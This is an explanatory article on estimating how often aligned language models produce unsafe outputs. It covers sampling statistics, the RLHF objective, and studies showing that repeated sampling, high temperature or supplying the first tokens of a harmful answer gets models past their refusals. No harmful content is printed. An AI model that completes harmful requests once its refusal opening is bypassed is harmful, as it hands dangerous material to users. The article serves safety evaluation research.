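# Measuring the risk of rare unsafe outputs in aligned language models

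## What an unsafe output is and how its probability is defined

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Most chat services add some randomness to this process, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Developers train the models to avoid toxic, dangerous or otherwise unacceptable text, which has made such text uncommon in ordinary use. To measure how uncommon it is, an evaluator must first decide what counts as unsafe, and which prompts and how many attempts the measurement covers.

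*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a joke that would make their grandfather laugh. The request is harmless, and the first few jokes will probably be harmless too. But if the user keeps sending the same request, one of the replies may eventually be a joke that demeans a minority. The prompt and the model stay the same, and only the random draw differs between replies.

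### From a prompt to a probability

A model builds its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, which is how Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, set up the problem:

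P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The operator can adjust how random the output is with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before the program turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely, and higher values flatten the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces essentially the same response every time. An evaluator who uses it sees one response per prompt and learns very little about the others that users may receive at temperature 1. For example, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found harmful responses to many more queries when they drew 10,000 samples per query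 than when they used greedy decoding.

After a model has learned to predict text from large collections of documents, its developers train it further, on examples and human preferences, to answer helpfully and decline harmful requests. This alignment training lowers the probability of unsafe responses.

Someone still has to decide which responses are unsafe. Davidov and colleagues include toxic language, disclosure of private information and defamatory deepfakes. A judge applies the chosen definition to label each response safe or unsafe. The judge, which Davidov and colleagues call the audit function, may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. Many automatic judges first produce a score, and the evaluator picks the threshold for counting a response as unsafe. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above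 as harmful. A threshold of 1.0 would have defined a rarer event. Judges also make mistakes, which matter more as real failures become rarer.

For a fixed model, settings and judge, the *unsafe probability* p(x) is the chance that one sampled response to prompt x is unsafe. Here x means the exact wording of everything the model receives, including any hidden instructions from the operator and the earlier turns of a conversation. Angell and colleagues, who call the same quantity query-risk, report that even innocent rewrites of a query can change it by several orders of magnitude, so p(x) should not be read as a property of a topic.

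The *average unsafe rate* is the mean of p(x) over a stated distribution of prompts. If each prompt x makes up a share w(x) of that distribution, the average is the sum of w(x) × p(x) over all prompts. The distribution has to be stated because the same model will have a very different average on homework questions than on requests for help with fraud.

### Waiting for the first unsafe response

Davidov and colleagues define the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*, T, as the position of the first unsafe response when someone repeatedly samples responses to the same prompt. If the first three responses are safe and the fourth is unsafe, T is 4.

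Suppose that the samples are independent and that each has the same unsafe probability p. For T to equal k, the first k − 1 responses must be safe and the next one unsafe, so

P(T = k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

The waiting time T has a geometric distribution. The probability that the first k responses are all safe is P(T > k) = (1 − p)ᵏ. Summing these probabilities over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives the mean of T, which is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. The mean of T can therefore be calculated from p(x), and p(x) from the mean. For example, a prompt with a one in a thousand probability of an unsafe response has a mean waiting time of 1,000 responses.

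The mean is a poor guide to any single run, though, because the standard deviation of T is almost as large as its mean. With p at one in a million, the average wait is a million responses, but half of all runs end by about the 693,000th response and roughly 1% end within the first 10,000. The expected further wait doesn't shrink during a safe run, so after 10,000 safe responses it is still a million.

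Davidov and colleagues use this same probability to show how little a small test can reveal. An evaluator who can sample only 10 responses to a prompt has about one chance in 100,000 of seeing an unsafe one. Usually, the evaluator learns only that T is greater than 10, and deriving a trustworthy lower bound on T from such cut-off records requires additional statistical methods.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when an evaluator sends the same prompt to an unchanged model in a series of fresh sessions, but it fails in several ordinary situations. Davidov and colleagues note that when a user regenerates a reply in ChatGPT, the outcome may depend on the earlier replies. Some systems feed a model's previous answer back to it for revision, and others give it tools whose availability or behaviour changes over time. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after every refusal departs furthest from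 independent sampling on a fixed prompt, because x itself changes.

In all these cases, T is still the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one, but its mean may no longer be 1/p(x). Let pⱼ be the chance that response j is unsafe, given that all the earlier ones were safe. The chance that the first k responses are all safe is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). As an invented example, suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each revision adds 0.1 percentage points. The attacker would need 37 attempts for an even chance of success, while a user who resends the original prompt in fresh sessions would need 693.

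### Two ways for unsafe outputs to be rare

A model's average unsafe rate can be low because very few prompts ever produce unsafe responses, or because many prompts produce them very rarely. Angell and colleagues similarly distinguish the distribution of inputs that elicit harmful outputs from the distribution of outputs that a model generates for any one input. They observe that most evaluations vary the inputs widely but take only one or a few outputs for each.

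Suppose a service receives one million different prompts, all equally often. With concentrated risk, ten of these prompts produce an unsafe output one time in ten and the rest never do. With spread risk, every prompt produces an unsafe output one time in a million. The average probability of an unsafe output is one in a million in both cases, even though the probabilities for individual prompts are very different.

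| | Concentrated risk | Spread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that can fail | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| p(x) for each of them | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Average unsafe rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Mean of T for each of them | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of any failure when testing 100,000 random prompts once each | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Chance of any failure when testing 1,000 random prompts 100 times each | 1.0% | 9.5% |

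Both tests in the table use a sampling budget (the total number of responses that an evaluator can generate and label) of 100,000. An evaluator who draws one response per prompt is about equally likely to see an unsafe response whether the risk is concentrated or spread, and could not tell from a single unsafe response which kind of risk it was. Drawing 100 responses per prompt limits the test to 1,000 prompts, so if the risk is concentrated, the evaluator will usually miss all ten bad prompts. If the test does include one of them, however, about ten of its 100 responses will be unsafe, which leaves little doubt that the prompt is a bad one. With spread risk, there is no such prompt to find. Blocking a short list of prompts would therefore remove concentrated risk but leave spread risk unchanged.

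The table also shows why converting an average rate into a waiting time is unreliable. At an average rate of one in a million, the mean wait under spread risk is a million responses for every prompt. Under concentrated risk, the mean wait is ten responses for the risky prompts, and the other prompts never produce an unsafe output. Real traffic presumably contains both patterns, with p(x) varying by many orders of magnitude between prompts.

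### Why scale matters

A rate of one in a million would be negligible for a program that a few hundred people use. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) said that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message draws one response, the expected number of unsafe outputs is the number of messages multiplied by the average unsafe rate over them:

2,500,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2,500 a day

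Liu and colleagues make the same calculation. The one-in-a-million rate is illustrative and isn't based on measurements of ChatGPT or any other product. At one in 100 million, the daily figure would be 25, and at one in 10,000 it would be 250,000.

The message count is also out of date. By August 2025 OpenAI's *Unlocking Economic Opportunity in the Golden State* (2025) put it at 3 billion a day, which raises the illustrative figure to 3,000. OpenAI's later *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives no new total, but it reports that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. In the summer of 2026 CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed one billion active users, compared with the 700 million ChatGPT users it had claimed a year earlier. The daily count is therefore probably well above 3 billion now.

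Whether the responses are independent does not affect the expected count of unsafe outputs, but it does affect how much the actual count varies from day to day. With independent responses and a stable mix of prompts, a mean of 2,500 would give between about 2,400 and 2,600 unsafe outputs on most days. If the risk came from a few prompts, the count would rise and fall with how often people sent them, and it could multiply overnight if one spread on social media.

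The expected number of failures also differs from the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues consider a smaller service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and correctly conclude that it would produce one a day on average. In a footnote, they equate this number with the probability of at least one harmful output, which is approximately right only when the expected count is far below one. If the queries are independent, the probability here is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the service would produce no harmful output on more than a third of days.

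### RealToxicityPrompts and the worst of 25 completions

Researchers were already sampling a prompt many times and recording the worst result before alignment training was widespread. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built about 100,000 prompts to test how easily models produced toxic language. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. Its score estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion.

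Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so a plain random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers therefore drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They cut every sentence in half and kept the first half as the prompt, which averaged about 12 tokens. About 22,000 of these prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic. Because the set oversamples toxic sentences, an average over it does not estimate the average unsafe rate of any real service.

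For each prompt the researchers generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They used nucleus sampling at a setting of 0.9, a method that draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability and discards the rest. They then reported two numbers:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It measures how bad the worst continuation tends to be.
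- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

They tested five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, that had learned from text without later alignment training. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, and between 44% and 60% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. On toxic prompts, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.78 and 82% to 90%. The 1,225 prompts that drew a continuation scoring 0.9 from all five models came close to the concentrated pattern. Many of these prompts were already toxic, and the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase.

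Gehman and colleagues also ran the models without a prompt. They generated 10,000 texts from each model and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to see how expected maximum toxicity grew with group size. It passed 0.5 within 100 texts for every model and 0.9 at around 1,000 texts for most of them. Two expected maximum toxicity figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of samples.

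In the terms defined above, and with 0.5 as the judge's threshold, toxicity probability is the share of prompts with T no greater than 25. This share does not determine the average unsafe rate. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, the share was 48%. It would be 48% if every prompt had an unsafe probability of about 2.6%, which would also be the average unsafe rate. It would also be 48% if 48% of prompts always failed and the others never did, but the average unsafe rate would then be 48%. Any average between these two is compatible with the published number.

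Later researchers reused the prompts and the idea of an automatic judge. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model, used both the dataset and the Perspective API, and said that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for applications. Davidov and colleagues used the dataset with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and a different toxicity classifier. They generated 500 responses for each training prompt and about 30 million responses in all. Twenty-five completions were enough for models that failed on a few per cent of attempts. But for a prompt with an unsafe probability of one in a million, the chance that 25 completions include an unsafe one is about one in 40,000.

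## Why alignment training makes unsafe outputs rare but not impossible

Gehman and colleagues tested language models that nobody had trained to avoid toxic text, and the models often produced it within 25 attempts. Alignment training makes such text much less likely by shifting the probabilities of a model's outputs, but the way a language model computes those probabilities means they are almost never exactly zero.

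### Why the probabilities stay above zero

At each step the model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. At temperature 1, if token i has logit zᵢ,

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a complete response is a product of token probabilities, so it is positive too, whether the response is a recipe for soup or a racist joke. Lowering one token's logit by 10 divides its odds by about 22,000, and lowering it by 20 divides them by about 485 million. Only a logit of minus infinity would give exactly zero, apart from values so small that the computer rounds them off.

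This argument alone proves very little, because one particular toxic paragraph might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and no realistic amount of traffic would produce it. But the unsafe probability p(x) is the total probability of all the responses that the judge would label unsafe, and there may be an enormous number of them. Only measurement can determine whether that total is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

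Many services set some probabilities to zero when they sample. Top-k decoding keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p decoding, the nucleus method used in *RealToxicityPrompts*, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. A response that requires a discarded token is impossible under those settings.

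Suppose a model answers a harmful request with "I" as the first token 92% of the time and "Sure" 3% of the time. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "I", so no reply can begin with "Sure". A reply can still begin with "I can show you" if "can" is kept at the next step. If the probabilities were instead 85% for "I" and 6% for "Sure", both tokens would be kept, and rescaling would raise "Sure" to 6.6%. Truncation therefore removes unsafe responses that contain even one improbable token, and it can make the remaining ones slightly more likely.

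Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used this kind of truncation in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 openly harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early aligned model from Meta, with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a failure. They then sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases found at least one failure for every request. A language-model judge, which also scored how specific and convincing each response was, found at least one for 50% of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the true figure is uncertain, but common truncation settings did not make this model's failures impossible.

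### What training with a KL penalty does to unsafe responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score responses as people would, then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. A model trained on the score alone could start to produce strange text that happens to score well, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

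Let π_ref(y | x) be the reference model's probability of response y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where both sums run over all responses. The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, puts it.

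*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model outputs, derives the solution step by step. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, and add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum,

r(x, y) − β(log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) × exp((λ − β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so all it can do is make the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as 1/Z(x) gives the usual form:

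π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of a prior belief, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Because the update is multiplicative, any response, however rare, that has a positive reference probability and a finite reward still has a positive probability afterwards.

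As an example, suppose the reference model gives an unsafe response to some prompt 10% of the time. Suppose also that every safe response earns the same reward and every unsafe one earns 10β less. The weight of the unsafe responses then shrinks by a factor of exp(−10), or about 0.000045, so

p = (0.1 × e⁻¹⁰) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.000005

The unsafe probability falls from one in ten to about five in a million. Widening the reward gap by another 2.3β would make it ten times smaller, and a total gap of 18.5β would bring it to one in a billion, but no finite gap would bring it to zero.

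This result depends heavily on the assumption that every unsafe response earns the low reward. If the reward model mistook 1% of unsafe responses for safe ones and gave them the full reward, the result would be about 1.1 in a thousand, more than 200 times higher. Nearly all the remaining unsafe responses would be ones the reward model had missed, so a larger penalty for recognised toxicity would hardly reduce the total.

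The formula describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise approximations of this objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed-form solution to train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Developers also train on example answers with no KL penalty. Every training run is finite, and a network cannot adjust the probability of each response independently of the others. A trained model's unsafe probability may therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives. With any of these methods, softmax keeps that probability above zero unless truncation sets it to zero.

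### How the first few tokens settle the reply

A refusal usually announces itself at once, with words such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This suggests splitting the unsafe probability of a harmful request by how the reply opens:

p(x) = P(refusal opening) × P(unsafe | refusal opening) + P(other opening) × P(unsafe | other opening)

Suppose a model fails to open with a refusal once in 10,000 replies, and half of those replies turn out unsafe. Suppose one in a million replies that do open with a refusal turns unsafe later. The total is about 51 unsafe replies per million, and 50 of them lack the opening refusal. Almost all the unsafe replies therefore occur because the random sampling of the first few tokens happened not to produce a refusal.

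In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and an aligned version of Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then forced the base versions of both models, which had not gone through alignment training, to begin their replies with a refusal. They found that the base models could already continue a refusal once it was started. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

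Qi and colleagues also gave aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue. As the number of supplied tokens grew, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. On harmful answers, the per-token KL divergence between the aligned and base models was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

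"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" finds that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response, and attributes this to what the model sees during training. People who write example refusals rarely begin with part of a harmful answer, so supervised training contains few examples of a response that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In RLHF, the reward applies to responses that the model generates. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely generates harmful openings, so training has little chance to penalise what follows them.

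In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that supervised training and DPO concentrate changes on the early tokens, assuming that later tokens are almost certain. In supervised training, the update to the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, this factor is 0.95. If it gives a later word 98%, because the sentence can hardly continue any other way, the factor is 0.02. Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. In two base Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5.

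Newer models show the same dependence on the opening. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of sampled replies to prompts the model had refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. The tendency to refuse exists before the first word. In all seven models tested, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy reply would be a refusal.

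*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested models later in a reply by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn and reading the model's internal state at those tokens. That state separated harmful from harmless text increasingly well as the response grew longer, while the state at the ordinary generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply even when, deep into it, the model still carries information that would support a refusal.

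Other training methods can spread the change over more of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but its method trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it reaches a decision token. The divergence extends over the whole assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through the safety of a request, reports high divergence throughout the response on safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. Shallowness therefore depends on the training method. However, divergence measures how much a distribution has changed, and a large change late in a response does not by itself establish that p(x) is smaller.

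### Ten thousand responses to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how many requests can still draw harmful answers from aligned models. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They added no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's training. Each of five aligned models produced one response per request under greedy decoding and then 10,000 at temperature 1, for a total of 3.13 million sampled responses per model. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

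| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B failed on one request. After 10,000 samples, it had failed on about 56. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number rose from five to more than 230. The share of requests with a failure kept growing as Angell and colleagues drew more samples, which one would expect if many requests have a small but nonzero probability of an unsafe output and these probabilities vary widely.

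Like toxicity probability in *RealToxicityPrompts*, these percentages are the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, and the rate per response may be far lower. If every request had a 1 in 7,400 chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, about 74% of requests would produce at least one in 10,000 attempts. The judge could also have inflated the percentages by flagging harmless responses.

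The two columns of the table differ in both temperature and number of responses, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) helps separate their effects. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Each response was labeled as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1, although not every change involved an unsafe response. Across the four models, the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as compliance. In his data, higher temperature made individual prompts less predictable without raising the average rate of full compliance, which suggests that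 the number of responses accounts for much of the increase that Angell and colleagues observed.

The number of samples per request also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This can happen when one model's risk is concentrated in a few requests and the other's is spread across many. Suppose model A responds harmfully half the time to 2% of requests and never to the rest, while model B has a 1 in 2,000 chance of responding harmfully to any request. With one sample per request, A responds harmfully to about 1% of requests and B to 0.05%. With 10,000 samples per request, A responds harmfully at least once to 2% of requests and B to more than 99%.

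Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, likewise found that models with similar scores on a shallow test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. The shallow test used three responses per prompt at temperature 0. His definition of failure includes incoherent text, so his rates cannot be compared directly with those of Angell and colleagues.

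### How far the result carries over

The StrongREJECT requests are openly harmful, so the table does not measure how often these models respond unsafely to ordinary requests, such as by insulting someone who asked for a recipe. The stability of the models' decisions also varies with the type of harmful request. In Larsen's data, decisions were unstable for 89% of 112 requests for copyrighted material and for none of the 15 self-harm prompts, where "unstable" means that fewer than 16 of 20 responses received the same label. A benchmark with more copyright requests would have made the same models look less reliable.

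The models are also small by current standards. Four of the five have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Phi-4 has 14 billion. Size does not explain the order in the table, because Olmo-3-7B had the lowest share and Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, had more than three times as many failures. Five models from four developers are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training. Angell and colleagues left reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to future work because of the compute required.

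Howard and colleagues extend the evidence to a model with 27 billion parameters, though with only ten samples per prompt. For each model, they selected the prompts that it refused under greedy decoding and counted those for which at least one sampled response was a coherent non-refusal. For the six models that ran with their default truncation settings, the share was 7% to 17% at temperature 1 and 15% to 38% at temperature 2. Being larger did not protect Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, which had a share of 14% at temperature 1, compared with 11% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. These figures are limited because the researchers switched off the reasoning modes of the models that had them, and because a response that doesn't refuse may be harmless, particularly as the test included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

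For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, a panel of judges labelled between 0.7% and 1.4% of the responses sampled at temperature 2 as harmful. This test is somewhat closer to ordinary use, but the prompts still came from safety benchmarks and few services run at such a high temperature.

Users of the largest commercial models receive the output of a system that includes more than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the provider's filter on incoming requests, the model's own refusal and a filter on the finished response. Of 97 harmful prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's model of July 2026, the provider's filter blocked 18.6% and the model itself refused 71.1%. These percentages come from one sample per prompt, so they don't measure failures as rare as one in 10,000.

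The same work did repeat some harmless prompts that six hosted models had refused, sampling four responses to each prompt. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these prompts on some attempts and answered them on others. Refusals are thus partly random in large hosted models too, although tests on harmless prompts don't measure the rate of unsafe answers.

Output filters reduce how often unsafe outputs reach users but may not eliminate them. If a model answers a request unsafely once in 10,000 attempts and the filter misses 5% of those answers, an unsafe answer reaches the user about once in 200,000 attempts. The miss rate used here has to be the rate for the unusual responses that this model produces, which may be higher than the filter's average on a standard test set.

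## Sampling directly, and what a test with no failures shows

An evaluator can estimate the probability p of an unsafe response by drawing many responses, having a judge label them and dividing the number of unsafe ones by the total. This is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, and if the judge makes no mistakes, the estimate is correct on average, however few responses the evaluator draws. With a well-aligned model, though, the test usually finds no unsafe responses, so the estimate is zero, which is almost certainly too low. A test with no failures still limits how large p could plausibly be.

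### What a clean test rules out

As with the waiting time T, the chance that n independent responses are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, the evaluator rejects every value of p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives, p_U, satisfies

(1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.05, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p_U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p_U is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean responses, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. After ten, the figures are 25.9% and 30%. At 99% confidence, the approximate bound is 4.6/n.

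Supporting the claim that p is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean, independent responses. A prompt with a p of one in a million would fail a ten-response test only once in 100,000 times, but passing that test only supports the claim that p is below about 26%. In the study by Angell and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B gave 10,000 clean responses to most of the requests, and p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 for each of those requests.

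Sampling 3 million responses to one prompt can be inexpensive if the model is small. Broadwater gives an example in which generating and judging 11,250 responses cost $0.95. At that price, 3 million would cost about $250, and doing the same for 10,000 prompts would cost about $2.5 million.

A model that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test. If p is exactly one in a million, 3 million responses will include at least one unsafe response 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, the model would need a p of about one in 28 million. An evaluator who reruns a failed test until the model passes also loses the guarantee. With p at one in a million, a model given five attempts has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

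The bound also assumes that the responses are independent. Larsen compared five responses to each prompt at temperature 0 and found that Llama 3.1 8B's were identical for 73.4% of prompts, so the repeats added no information for those prompts. Broadwater adds that responses from a hosted service may be correlated through shared state or temporary server conditions, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

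The bound applies to p(x) if all n responses are to one prompt x, and to the average unsafe rate if the test draws one response to each of n prompts sampled at random from a service's traffic. Without further assumptions about how p(x) varies, a test that draws 100 responses to each of 1,000 random prompts gives a bound on the average of 3/1,000, not 3/100,000. This is because if 0.3% of prompts always failed and the rest never did, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would include none of the failing ones about 5% of the time, regardless of the number of responses per prompt.

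### When a few failures appear

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Suppose k of n responses are unsafe. The lower end, p_L, is the value of p at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end, p_U, is the value at which k or fewer would. With C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j responses out of n,

Σ C(n, j) p_Lʲ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summing from j = k to n

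Σ C(n, j) p_Uʲ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summing from j = 0 to k

The interval uses the exact binomial distribution, so it contains the true p at least 95% of the time, even when there are very few failures.

| Failures in 10,000 responses | Estimate per 10,000 | 95% interval per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

The upper end after zero failures is 3.7/n here, not 3/n, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with so few failures because it includes negative probabilities after one failure and has zero width after none.

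For ten failures in 10,000 samples, the interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues use this case in a footnote to warn that their 10,000-sample estimates are imprecise for rare failures. They misprint the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is smaller than the lower end, instead of 1.8 × 10⁻³.

The upper end of the interval is about 220 times the lower end after one failure, four times after ten and 1.5 times after 100. At a failure rate of one in a million, an evaluator needs ten million responses on average to see ten failures, and 100 million to see 100.

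### More prompts or more responses per prompt

With a fixed sampling budget, each extra response to one prompt leaves one fewer for the others. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 prompts, of which 100 have a p(x) of 0.001 and the rest never fail. Ten responses to each prompt make 100,000 responses, and the expected number of failures is 100 × 10 × 0.001 = 1. A test that finds one failure gives the correct average unsafe rate for the set but identifies only one of the 100 risky prompts, and 37% of such tests would find no failures. To give each risky prompt a 95% chance of failing at least once, the evaluator would need about 3,000 responses per prompt, or 30 million in total.

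The best allocation therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants the average or the risky prompts. For the average, suppose the evaluator draws prompts at random and takes k responses to each, for a total of N responses. The variance of the estimated average is

[μ(1 − μ) + (k − 1)σ²] / N

where μ is the true average unsafe rate and σ² is the variance of p(x) between prompts. Responses to the same prompt share its p(x), so each additional one tells the evaluator less about the average than a response to a fresh prompt would. One response per prompt is best as long as new prompts are easy to obtain. In the earlier example of concentrated risk, moving from one response per prompt to 100 makes the variance almost 11 times larger. If every prompt has the same p(x), σ² is zero and the move costs nothing.

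In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured both the average and the number of failing prompts. They used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on risk categories from regulations and policies. At a temperature of 0.2, they drew five responses to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

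| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses in the 5-response run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses in the 150-response run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed in the 5-response run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed in the 150-response run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the 5-response run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-response run | 790 | 214 |

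For Qwen, the number of failing prompts doubled while the average hardly moved. Most of the unsafe responses came from prompts that failed often. In the longer run, the prompts with any failure produced an average of about 41 unsafe responses each, and five responses are usually enough to catch a prompt that fails that often. Prompts that fail once or twice in 150 attempts add many to the number of failing prompts but very little to the average. Some prompts may also be counted as failing because of labelling errors, since the judge agreed with a human annotator on only 80% of 200 responses.

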